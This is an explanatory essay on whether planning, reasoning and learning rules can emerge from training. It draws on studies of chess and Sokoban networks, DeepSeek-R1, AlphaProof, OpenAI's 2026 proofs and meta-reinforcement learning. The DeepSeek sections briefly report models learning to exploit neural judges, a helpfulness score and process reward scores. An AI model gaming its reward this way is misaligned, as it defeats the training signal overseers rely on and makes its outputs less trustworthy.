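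To test whether the network considers the rook's move before it moves the knight, the team ran it again on a slightly altered board and copied the activations for one square from that run into the original. Copying the activations for the square where the rook would land greatly reduced the probability of the knight move. Across all the puzzles, copying those for the destination of the player's second move had an average effect equivalent to reducing the first move's probability from 50 to 13 percent. For the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role, the average effect was equivalent to a reduction from 50 to 37 percent.

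They also found a connection, a single number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, that carries information from the destination of the later move to the destination of the immediate one. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero reduced the probability of the correct move by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 18 percent. A probe identified the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

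But this network, like Ruoss and colleagues' chess player, had learned from a programmed search, in this case the tree search of an earlier Leela model. The experiment therefore shows that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step, can produce look-ahead, but not that rewards alone would have produced it in chess. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions.

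A network can contain look-ahead that doesn't determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek calculated which move the Leela network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, including some immediate checkmates, an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles, since probes could identify a later move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles the network solved.

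In 87 percent of these failures, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations so that the opponent's threats had less influence on its choice of move, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had failed. The tree search that produces the training targets would have given the correct moves an average of 93 percent of its visits, so training had not taught the network to reject them.

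The final layer still improves play overall. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different depths, the full network was rated about 600 Elo points higher than the version without the last layer. Preferring safe moves usually works, and fails mainly in positions chosen because the winning move looks dangerous. Leela therefore seems to use both planning and rules of thumb.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

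Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a different sort of forward planning in a language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings, and it then wrote a line ending with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activations for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending with "habit". When they inserted the activations for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

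The model therefore represented a future word and adjusted the words before it to fit. It is less clear how it evaluated the candidates. The 2025 Sokoban paper points out that Lindsey and colleagues' explanations apply only to the prompts they examined, whereas an explanation based on the weights applies to every input. The experiment is also weak evidence that a network can learn to plan from a score alone, since Claude had learned from human text, including poems by people who choose their rhymes in advance. It is stronger evidence that a general-purpose network can learn to prepare for something several steps ahead without a component designed to do so.

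### When training favours planning

The Sokoban experiments suggest that varied levels are important, both because they stop the agent from memorising solutions and because they make learning easier. Guez and colleagues found that networks trained on 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their own training levels than networks trained on larger sets did. This is probably because a large set includes enough easy levels for the agent to make progress before it tackles hard ones.

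Mistakes that can't be undone also make planning more useful. A robot that takes a wrong turn in an ordinary maze can walk back, so a habit of trying corridors may be enough. In Sokoban, one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The circling and the benefit of delaying the first push fit this explanation, but they are indirect evidence. A direct test would be to train the same network on a version of Sokoban where the agent can also pull boxes.

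A network also needs enough calculation per move to extend a plan before it acts. After training on 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) had a success rate 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller version that passed through one layer once per move, the gap was 33.5 points. The calculation doesn't have to come from repeating the same layers. A version with nine different layers learned more slowly at first, but eventually solved 94 percent of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 91.5 percent for DRC(3,3). The amount of calculation is not all that matters, since an ordinary recurrent network whose memory wasn't laid out like the board solved only 74 percent of the easier levels.

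### The argument against internal search

A common argument for expecting search inside trained networks is that search is a compact way to play well. The instruction "try the possible moves and choose the one with the best result" can replace an enormous table of good moves, so if training favoured short programs, it would tend to find search.

Ivan Vendrov disputed this in 2022 in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. Gradient descent normally adjusts a network with a fixed number of weights and a fixed amount of calculation per move, so a solution that would fit into a smaller program earns no extra reward. Search also uses calculation and memory that could go towards choosing good moves directly. Vendrov therefore thinks a diffuse collection of rules of thumb is more likely than search. His argument doesn't rule out other kinds of learned internal optimisation. He contrasts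 gradient descent with evolution, but the evolution strategies that engineers run on networks usually keep the size fixed too, so his argument should also apply to them.

DRC(3,3) is a partial counterexample to Vendrov's argument. Although its size was fixed, training produced competing routes and a way to choose between them. This probably took little extra computation, because each layer performs the same calculation on every square at once and can extend ten routes in the time it takes to extend one. Vendrov's argument applies better to a search that must examine positions one at a time, and no one has found such a search in the Sokoban network. The limit on computation was also less strict than the argument assumes, since the agent could walk in circles to gain more time to compute. A language model can similarly get more computation by writing out its reasoning before it answers.

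Leela fits the argument better. It has to choose a move after a single pass through its layers, and it combines look-ahead with rules of thumb that sometimes override it. But its look-ahead still matters in many difficult positions, so the single-pass limit evidently didn't prevent the network from learning it.

### From puzzles to larger problems

The Sokoban networks started with random weights and learned from rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels, without human games, human text or programmed search. They show that at least one kind of planning can develop from rewards alone, which supports Christiano's claim that a score can be enough. Leela and Claude cannot support the claim in this way.

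But Sokoban is unusually favourable to this kind of planning. The agent can see the whole board and has only four possible actions, each of which changes only nearby squares. The network's memory also has the same layout as the board, so it can represent a route by activating the squares along it, whereas a task such as negotiating a contract has no such grid.

Even within Sokoban, the learned method has limits. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output stage so that it could handle boards of any size. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels more than ten squares wide and tall. It also solved simple zigzag corridors on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares, but failed on all larger ones, however much time it had to compute. Its method of extending routes evidently became unreliable over long distances, even when the problem required no difficult choices.

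Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban network with a more common, non-recurrent design. Planning is therefore not limited to one game or to DRC networks. The researchers write that it is still an open question whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in a general environment.

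## Reasoning and proof without a logic engine

The Sokoban networks could learn to plan because the computer always detected when a box reached its target. Arguments often have no such signal, and a proof with a hidden mistake can look just like a correct one. This is roughly why Christiano found logic more puzzling than search, which he expected to fit into his plans without much trouble.

### Questions without feedback

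Christiano's essay on Arbital starts from the fact that a learner needs a measure of success it can observe or calculate. A reinforcement learner has its reward, and an image classifier has the share of labels it gets right. But people also want to know things like the mass of the Higgs boson, where the learner has no external check on whether it has succeeded. Christiano treats logic as one of the simplest cases of this problem, because a logical question can have an exact meaning and still give a learner nothing to observe.

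His toy example is a program f that is easy to write down but would take far too long to run. It has two inputs, x and y, and outputs 0 or 1. The task is to find, for a given x, a y that makes f output 1. If f ran quickly, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning, since the learner could try different values of y and earn a reward for each success. But because f is too slow to run, the learner never gets a reward.

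Factoring a small number is an easy-to-check example. Let x be 8,051, and let y be two whole numbers greater than 1 that should multiply to x. One multiplication shows whether a guess for y is right, and 83 and 97 are correct because their product is 8,051.

Chess provides a version that is hard to check. Let x be a position, y a move, and let f output 1 if the move wins against every possible defence. The rules of chess define f completely, but no computer could work through all the continuations from the opening position. Chess programs instead learn from whether they beat an actual opponent. This makes them very strong, but winning a game doesn't show that a move would also beat a perfect opponent.

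A learner could practise on easier questions instead. Computers have solved every chess position with seven pieces or fewer, so a network could learn from those and then evaluate positions with more pieces. Christiano is sceptical, because nobody could tell whether the network was still right about the harder positions. Training it on people's best guesses would only teach it to predict those guesses.

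Taylor makes a similar objection in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*. She writes that object recognition suits learning because it gets feedback, which philosophy lacks. People can grade philosophical arguments, but a grader needs some way of telling good arguments from bad ones, and the grades leave that ability unexplained. If a hundred graders scored a policy's answers on whether it is wrong to break a promise to someone who has died, the policy would learn to write what they like. Taylor's example is harder than Christiano's chess example because the right answer in chess at least has an agreed definition, even if nobody can calculate it.

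Both arguments are about where the training signal comes from, and they don't show that a trained policy can't reason about questions on which it never had feedback. Natural selection produced people who do number theory without ever selecting for that ability. Reasoning that develops because it helps with checkable questions might also work on others, and experiments can partly show how far it does.

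Christiano also sketched a way to use logical consistency as feedback. One network, P, gives every statement a probability, and a second network, A, earns rewards for finding contradictions in P's answers. For example, the probability that White can force a win should equal the probability that White can force a win and some statement X is true, plus the probability that White can force a win and X is false. If P gives these probabilities as 70, 50 and 10 percent, respectively, it receives a penalty. The scoring applies the rules of logic, and P can learn whatever way of reasoning works best. This freedom is useful because formal rules are often a clumsy way to think. Someone who hears several facts about the order of three objects does better to picture them on a line than to list every inequality.

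Christiano himself points out a serious flaw in the game. P will always have some contradictions left, so A can keep finding trivial ones forever without making P any better at the question people care about. He had no good way to make A ask relevant questions.

### How a right answer can train an argument

Researchers have made more progress with questions whose answers a computer can check. As in the earlier GRPO example, a pretrained language model writes several solutions to the same problem. A program gives each solution 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and nobody marks the individual steps. Training then makes the whole text of the successful solutions, including the reasoning, more probable and the failures less probable.

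Good habits can spread this way without anyone rewarding them directly. Suppose the model checks its arithmetic in a quarter of its solutions, and these are right 60 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the others. The average reward is 0.45, so the checked solutions earn 0.15 more than this on average and the others earn 0.05 less. Training therefore makes checking more common.

Bad reasoning can be rewarded too. If two sign errors cancel out, the answer is right and training reinforces both errors along with the rest of the solution. Over many problems this effect should mostly disappear, because careless solutions are wrong more often. But the reward still only favours reasoning that leads to right answers, and such reasoning is not always valid.

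### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including much mathematics and code. Developers usually fine-tune such a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped that stage because they suspected human examples would limit what the model could discover.

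The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. A program judged accuracy by matching the final answer or running code against test cases. The format reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The team did not use another neural network as the judge because they had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training.

Each training step used 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, and GRPO updated the policy. The 10,400 steps used about 5.3 million solutions in total. The team tracked progress on the 2024 AIME, where every answer is a whole number. Accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average human competitor's. When the model attempted each problem 16 times and gave its most common answer, accuracy reached 86.7 percent.

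The solutions also became much longer, although the reward did not favor length. The model began to check its work, go back after a mistake and try other approaches. At one stage it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often. In one solution it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and then started again from the original equation. The phrase is weak evidence of anything, because the model had learned from text in which people write such things. The rise in accuracy shows that going back was useful.

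Part of the growth in length depended on the team's decision to double the maximum length of a solution to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps. Both length and accuracy then jumped. Writing more lets a language model calculate more, much as walking in circles did for the Sokoban agent, so the limit on length restricts how much it can calculate.

Extra text helps because each part can build on earlier parts. Guo and colleagues compared the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not trained to reason at length. On the AIME, taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent. The 64 attempts were independent, so none could correct a mistake in another. DeepSeek-R1 reached 79.8 percent with single attempts. On a wider set of competition problems, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens for easy problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest.

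The base model may have copied its reasoning from the output of earlier reasoning models. DeepSeek's researchers concede that some of the web pages it learned from contained answers by OpenAI's models. They therefore repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-weight mathematics model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3 percent on the AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary fine-tuned version. The result is much weaker than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, but copying can't easily explain it.

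DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a solution and did poorly at open-ended tasks such as writing. For DeepSeek-R1, the team added worked examples, about 800,000 supervised samples and a learned score for helpfulness. They used the score only for the last 400 steps because the model began to exploit it. They worked around Christiano's problem, without solving it, by choosing questions with short answers and leaving out mathematical proofs, because a program can't easily tell whether a proof in ordinary language is correct.

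### Why tree search and step-by-step rewards did not help

Guo and colleagues also tried the method that had worked for Go. They had the model break its solutions into steps and used Monte Carlo tree search to explore different continuations, with a second network estimating how promising each was. They then trained both networks on the solutions the search found.

The first difficulty was that text has vastly more possible continuations than a board game. The team limited how far the search could expand each point in the tree, but then the search often got stuck on mediocre solutions. The second difficulty was improving the network that judged unfinished solutions. AlphaGo improved because its value network kept getting better, and the team couldn't reproduce this with text. A likely reason, which they give elsewhere in the paper, is that a model that reasons at length may later take back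 what it has written, so an unfinished solution is a poor guide to the final answer.

The team also tried a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. Such a model could in principle solve the credit assignment problem by rewarding the good steps in a failed solution, but the team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether a step was correct. Human labelling was too slow, and models labelled steps unreliably. The policy also learned to exploit the scores, so the team would have had to keep retraining the reward model.

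Search may still be useful for reasoning despite these failures. The team found that tree search could improve answers when added to a model after training, and that process rewards helped pick the best of several solutions. The team also says that others may succeed where it failed. The failures do show that in early 2025, a skilled team with a strong reason to add search got better results without it.

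### Search over formal proofs

Search works much better if a computer can check every step, as it can in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Lean users build a proof with commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. For example, a tactic for proof by induction replaces one goal with two, proving the first case and proving that each case implies the next. A small core program, the kernel, verifies the finished proof.

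*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes formal proof as a game for AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system modelled on AlphaZero. The position is the current list of assumptions and goals, and a move is a tactic. Each tactic loses one point, so short proofs score best. If a goal splits into two parts that need three and seven more tactics, only the longer part counts, so the score is −7 rather than −10.

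A network with 3 billion weights proposes tactics and estimates how hard the remaining proof will be, and a tree search explores the proposals. A tactic can be almost any string of text, so the search samples tactics from the network instead of listing every possibility. At some points in the tree one successful tactic is enough, but where a goal has split into parts, the search has to prove all of them.

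The training also relied heavily on human work. The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then from some 300,000 steps in proofs that people had written in Lean. For the reinforcement learning, DeepMind needed far more problems than anyone had translated into Lean, so a language model translated about a million problems into 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still earn its reward by proving or disproving the resulting statements.

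AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 chip-days. After training, increasing the search time per problem from two minutes to twelve hours on one chip raised the share of olympiad test problems solved by over 10 percentage points. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on those before returning to the original. This raised the share solved by another 15 percentage points, but could take hundreds of chip-days per problem.

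At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and the combined score was equivalent to a silver medal, though the computation took days. The researchers found limitations on other kinds of difficult problems, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025).

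AlphaProof answers part of Christiano's question about logic. It may be very hard to determine whether a statement is true, but Lean can easily check a proposed proof. Lean therefore provides feedback on some questions that otherwise have none, which makes them like factoring. But the system earns a reward only if it finds a proof or a disproof. Christiano also wanted sensible estimates, such as that a statement is 80 percent likely to be true, and Lean can't reward those.

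### Olympiad proofs in ordinary language

A year later, general language models did better without Lean. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at that year's olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in English within the contestants' time limit of two sessions of four and a half hours each.

OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem. Scientific American, which interviewed two members of the team, presented this as a step towards stopping models from making up answers. If a model can detect that it hasn't found a proof, people can put more trust in the proofs it does give.

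Lean checked every step of AlphaProof's proofs, so nobody needed to read them for errors, but human experts had to grade the proofs that other models wrote in English. Those models, however, could work from the organisers' original wording, whereas people translated AlphaProof's test problems into Lean by hand.

It is less clear how the 2025 models learned to write proofs, given that DeepSeek had excluded proofs as too hard to check. The companies credited new reinforcement learning methods but published few details. Training on problems with short answers may have carried over to proofs, or other models may have graded the proofs during training. The first explanation, if true, would be limited evidence against Christiano's doubts about generalising from easy questions to hard ones, because he was mainly worried about questions where nobody can check the result, and olympiad graders can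 check proofs.

### Research mathematics in 2026

Even experts may need months to decide whether a research proof is right. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research-level problems of First Proof, a test set by mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review".

More substantial claims followed in May, when OpenAI published a model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 1 August it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results that an early version of its model Astra produced on long-standing problems. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the results range from high-dimensional geometry to the theory behind some kinds of encryption,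 and Anthropic and Google have also reported advances.

The August release came with a Lean proof for each of the ten results. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no uses of "sorry", which marks a missing step in a Lean proof. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account that the model first found the arguments, people then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model afterwards translated the arguments into Lean. On this account, Lean confirmed the discoveries after the model had made them, whereas in AlphaProof it guides the search.

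OpenAI put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000 in tokens. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read this as the cost of each solution, which OpenAI's wording doesn't support. More importantly, he noticed that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. If it had attempted a thousand, ten successes would suggest luck and a good proof checker rather than reliable mathematical ability.

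A complete Lean proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from the definitions, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. If a theorem about even numbers is accidentally stated for numbers that are both even and odd, Lean will accept a one-line proof, because there are no such numbers. Checking the statement is much easier than reading a 249-page manuscript, but it needs people who understand the subject. They also have to judge whether a result is new and whether it matters.

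### Three roles for logic

These systems use programmed logic in different places. It can be inside the reasoner, where hand-written rules carry out the steps of an argument. It can judge the output during training and supply the reward. It can also be a tool that a model calls when needed.

| System | Inside the reasoner | As judge during training | As a tool on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | No | Only answer matching and code tests | No |
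| AlphaProof | Yes, Lean carries out every tactic | Yes, Lean | No, the system uses Lean at every step |
| Olympiad models of 2025 | No | Not disclosed | No |
| Astra, August 2026 | No, by OpenAI's account | Not disclosed | Yes, to formalise finished arguments |

Christiano's claim, as interpreted here, rules out only the first role. A judge belongs to the environment, like the rules that determine who has won a game of Go, and the finished model can reason without it. A tool the model has learned to use, like the robot's route planner, also belongs to the environment. DeepSeek-R1-Zero therefore shows that a system can learn to reason well without a logic engine, though it didn't learn this from a score alone, because it was pretrained on human text. AlphaProof shows how much a logic engine can add, but it is a hybrid.

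Learning may be able to take over all of the reasoning in mathematics and still depend for its reward on a proof checker, a few thousand lines of hand-written logic. The checker is small compared with a theorem prover because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Without it, or experts to replace it, there would be no trustworthy reward for proofs.

### The case for exact learning

A model can reason well on average and still make mistakes that no logic engine would make. György, Lattimore and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) that these mistakes result from how people train such models. Statistical learning minimises the average error on questions like those in the training data. Sound deduction requires being right on every well-formed question, so it needs what they call exact learning, which minimises the error on the worst question.

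György and colleagues show how much high test accuracy can differ from exact correctness, using two simple rules that compare a pair of 50-bit numbers. One rule answers yes if the first number is larger than the second, and the other also answers yes if they are equal. On random pairs, the rules disagree about once in a quadrillion cases, so a learner that picks the wrong rule will look perfect in any realistic test. They prove that with fewer than about 560 trillion random examples, every learner has at least a one in four chance of failing to identify at least one of the rules.

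The first theorem covers any learner that gets random examples, not just neural networks. A second theorem covers learners without a built-in preference between certain alternatives, such as a network that would learn equally well if every yes in its data became a no. Such a learner will struggle with a particular rule, not just with some rule in the set. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning on randomly chosen questions, because a type of question that almost never comes up has almost no effect on the average reward.

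The examples don't have to be random, and a single pair of equal numbers is enough to tell the two rules apart. More generally, György and colleagues prove that for any rule of this kind about two 50-bit numbers, some set of at most 202 examples is enough to teach it to one standard type of learner. But teachers have to know which rule they want to teach, and more powerful learners generally need larger sets.

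György and colleagues tested a transformer on simple logic puzzles, in which a model receives some facts and if-then rules and has to say whether a conclusion follows. Earlier researchers had found that a network could answer such puzzles almost perfectly, yet do no better than guessing when the puzzles were generated in a slightly different way. György and colleagues trained their transformer to write out the deductions one by one, and it solved every test puzzle generated the same way as its training puzzles and 99.9 percent of those generated differently. They count this as a failure of exact learning, which is fair by their definition, but the improvement is more striking than the remaining errors. However, the model learned the procedure from training examples that spelled out the steps, not through rewards.

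Small error rates matter more in long arguments. If each step is right 99.9 percent of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, an argument of a thousand steps will be free of errors only 37 percent of the time. Checking earlier steps and going back, which DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to do from its rewards, is one defence against such errors.

Their evidence about commercial models is older and includes mistakes in counting and elementary word problems, and GPT-4's 0.6 percent success rate on travel planning. They acknowledge that newer models often fix the reported failures, but expect people to keep finding similar ones. The gold medals came a few weeks after their paper, and the August proofs a year later. These results showed that statistical training can produce long, difficult deductions despite such failures.

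Their claim is about reliability, which the newer results barely address. Ten verified proofs show that a model can reason correctly, but not that it always does, especially when the number of failures is unknown. A good test would be to give the newest models thousands of new variations on easy puzzles and count the mistakes, since success on famous problems is weak evidence of how often a model fails on simple ones.

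The claim in György and colleagues' title, that general intelligence requires exactness, is also doubtful. People make mistakes in simple arithmetic, and mathematicians publish false proofs. They get reliable results by checking each other's work, and a model can get them by using a proof checker. György and colleagues agree that when the problem is already in formal language, errors by the learned part can only slow such a system down and can't make it accept a false proof.

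They are concerned with problems that start out in ordinary language. A person or program has to translate these into formal statements, and a mistake in translation can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. They cite one learned translator that was right 76 percent of the time on familiar problems and 46 percent on unfamiliar ones. Mathematicians can read ten formal statements and confirm that they match the original problems. For a question about a tax return or a building contract, there may be no agreed formal statement to compare, and a complete AI would have to rely on reasoning that no program can certify.

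## Whether the learning algorithm itself can be learned

A model that reasons well still has to keep learning after training. A model working for a company has to learn how the accounts work, which supplier delivers late, and which of its own past answers were wrong. The training data can't include all of this, because some of it hasn't happened yet.

A system can keep learning in two ways. People can write a learning rule, such as PPO or Q-learning, and leave it running after training so that the weights keep changing. Or an outer algorithm can find a way of learning, much as training found a way of planning in the Sokoban networks. Both fit Christiano's claim, since a learning rule written by people is neither search nor logic. But if an outer algorithm can find a good rule, people may need to write only a mediocre one to start with. Otherwise, they have to design one good enough for a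 complete AI.

### Learning with fixed weights

A two-armed bandit is a pair of slot machines. Suppose one pays out on 90 percent of pulls and the other on 10 percent, and a coin toss before each episode determines which is which. Any policy without memory averages half a payout per pull, but one that remembers its first result can do much better. If the first machine paid, it has a 0.9 probability of being the 90 percent machine, so pulling it again pays with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it didn't pay, switching gives the same 0.82.

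A recurrent network can keep the results of past choices in its activations. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, a network for a two-choice task gets three inputs after each choice: whether it earned a reward, whether it went left and whether it went right. Suppose a similar network chooses between two slot machines and combines these inputs into one number, h, which starts at 0. After each pull, it multiplies h by 0.8, then adds 1 if the result favours the left machine (left paid, or right didn't) or subtracts 1 if it favours the right one. It chooses left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2h)).

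| Pull | Result | h afterwards | Chance of choosing left next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0 | 50% |
| Left | Pays | 1 | 88% |
| Left | Nothing | −0.2 | 40% |
| Right | Pays | −1.16 | 9% |

The weights, 0.8 and 2, stay the same throughout. Only h changes, but after three pulls the network has learned to prefer the right machine. When the next episode starts, h goes back to 0 and the network can learn the opposite.

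An ordinary policy gradient can find these weights if it adds up the reward over whole episodes and the network keeps its memory from one pull to the next. The good machine also has to vary between episodes. If it were always the left one, training would store "left" in the weights and the network would not need to learn during an episode. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that this training also encourages exploration without a separate reward, because a network that quickly identifies what kind of task it faces earns more in the remaining attempts.

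In *RL²* (2016), Duan, Schulman and colleagues tested the idea by training a recurrent network with TRPO on randomly generated bandits with 5 to 50 machines. They compared it with methods that mathematicians had designed for this problem. With ten machines and 100 pulls, the network's total reward averaged 83.5, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random choices. The Gittins index is optimal when the pulls never end and later rewards count for less. The network could do slightly better here because it was trained for exactly 100 pulls. Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind proposed much the same method, also in 2016.

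With 50 slot machines and 500 pulls, the network trained by reinforcement learning earned 439, compared with 464 for the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, and this network performed as well as the index. The network could therefore represent the better method, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it. The pattern was similar in small random environments with ten situations and five actions. The network beat every hand-designed method when it had up to 50 attempts at each environment, but was 3 percent behind the best one when it had 100. A learning algorithm evidently becomes harder to learn as the period over which it must earn rewards gets longer.

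### An agent that adapts in minutes

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team tried this on a far larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agent, AdA, sees a simulated three-dimensional world through a first-person camera. Each task has a goal and some rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they touch and leave a purple cube behind. Some or all of the rules may be hidden, so the agent has to discover them by experiment. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets and the agent keeps its memory.

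The world allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. The team created a pool of 25 billion, and an automatic procedure selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at each stage. The single-player version had 353 million weights and trained for 100 billion steps. The agent receives 7.5 observations per second, so its training equals about 420 years of play if each step is one observation.

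After training, AdA's weights stayed fixed. It did better with more attempts on over 80 percent of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. It typically tried combinations of objects until one worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. The team also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to AdA and to human players. Both improved with practice, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as the humans. The comparison of absolute scores is less reliable because the human players complained of lag. People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which rarely came up in training.

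AdA is not purely model-free, because its training method uses a small learned model that predicts rewards, values and action probabilities up to four steps ahead. But it doesn't run a programmed tree search when it acts, and nobody wrote its procedure for experimenting. Human design still mattered a great deal. An ordinary recurrent network failed to adapt in the same tasks where networks with attention, which can look back at particular moments in their memory, succeeded. Choosing training tasks at random also gave much worse results.

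AdA's learning within a task is also limited. Its standard memory reaches back at most 1,800 observations, or about four minutes, and the agent loses everything in that memory when the episode ends. It can work out which objects to combine, but it can't learn a skill that takes a year of practice, such as a trade.

### Byrnes's case against the evolution analogy

People who expect training to produce a complete AI often compare it to human evolution. Byrnes disputes this comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, which he wrote in 2021. He defines the analogy by three conditions:

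1. People write an outer algorithm, which searches automatically for an inner one.
2. The outer algorithm does most of the real design work, and people don't understand how the result operates. Tuning a few settings in a program that people designed doesn't count.
3. The inner algorithm is the AGI by itself. It can answer a hard question without the outer algorithm running, just as people can solve problems without waiting for their descendants to evolve.

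Byrnes thinks any two of these may well be true of the first AGI, but not all three. AdA satisfies all three but is narrow, so his claim is about what will work for a complete AI.

He prefers another analogy, "genome = code". The human genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, learning during a person's lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult's thinking corresponds to the trained system. Engineers take the place of evolution. Here, the learning rule keeps changing the AI's weights while people use it. If someone asks a difficult question, what the system learns in the first five minutes may be essential to what it works out in the next five.

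Byrnes's main argument is that automated design works best for programs that run quickly and are too complicated for people to write. Speed matters because automated design tries out a program an enormous number of times. Image recognition meets both requirements, since a network can classify thousands of pictures per second and no one could write down everything that distinguishes a truck from a bus. He argues that learning algorithms are the opposite, because they often run for weeks on a supercomputer and rest on a few simple principles, such as gradient descent and the expectation that things seen before will appear again.

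This problem is worse if every trial has to start from scratch. A person needs years to acquire common sense. If an early AGI needed even a few months, the outer algorithm would get only a handful of results in the time its owners were willing to run it, which is enough to adjust some settings but not to find a learning algorithm.

Starting the inner algorithm with plenty of knowledge would shorten the trials but weaken the incentive to learn. Suppose the reward is for answering questions about a biology textbook. The system can succeed by learning from the textbook during the trial or by already knowing what it contains, and the more it knows, the less it gains from learning. Humans don't have this problem because the genome is too small to hold much knowledge of the world, so the brain has to learn. AdA's training partly addresses the problem by varying the hidden rules between tasks, so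 that AdA could not know them in advance. But those rules were simple, and Byrnes is concerned with whole fields of knowledge in which each idea builds on earlier ones.

Byrnes also expects a learning algorithm inside a network to run slowly. When programmers write a sorting routine, they use the computer's circuits for storing, comparing and copying data. A network that learns to sort has to do it mostly by multiplying matrices, and no existing compiler can recognise the result and replace it with efficient code. He thinks this could make the system slower by many orders of magnitude, in addition to the computation needed to find the algorithm.

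### What the commenters replied

One commenter accused Byrnes of ignoring the Bitter Lesson. In the 2019 essay of that name, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. If that is true of chess and vision, it might also be true of designing learning algorithms. Byrnes answered that Sutton warns against programming facts about the world, such as the value of a queen in chess, and that all the essay's success stories are learning algorithms written by people.

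The essay's examples support Byrnes, but they can't settle whether the learning algorithm itself can be learned. People also hand-wrote parts of older chess programs because they didn't yet know how to make a program learn them. Testing whether automatic search for learning rules keeps improving with more computing power would settle the question.

The same commenter pointed to 2021 work by John Co-Reyes and others, in which an evolutionary search found temporal-difference learning. Byrnes was not impressed, because the researchers had deliberately chosen a search space that contained it. By his calculation, the search contributed at most 104 bits of information, about as much as six or seven 16-bit network weights, while humans wrote the rest of the algorithm in thousands of lines of code.

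Other commenters thought Byrnes had defined learning too narrowly. He had written that an AGI should be able to read a book and then understand its subject better. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, could already read an article and answer questions about it without changing its weights, and nobody had programmed that ability. Byrnes replied that this kind of learning doesn't go far enough. Someone who learns to repair bicycles learns thousands of connected facts about chains, gears and how a loose chain feels to the rider. He doubts that activations can hold so much in a form that is easy to search and build on. It would also be strange if a system that learned English in training and French afterwards stored the two languages in completely different ways.

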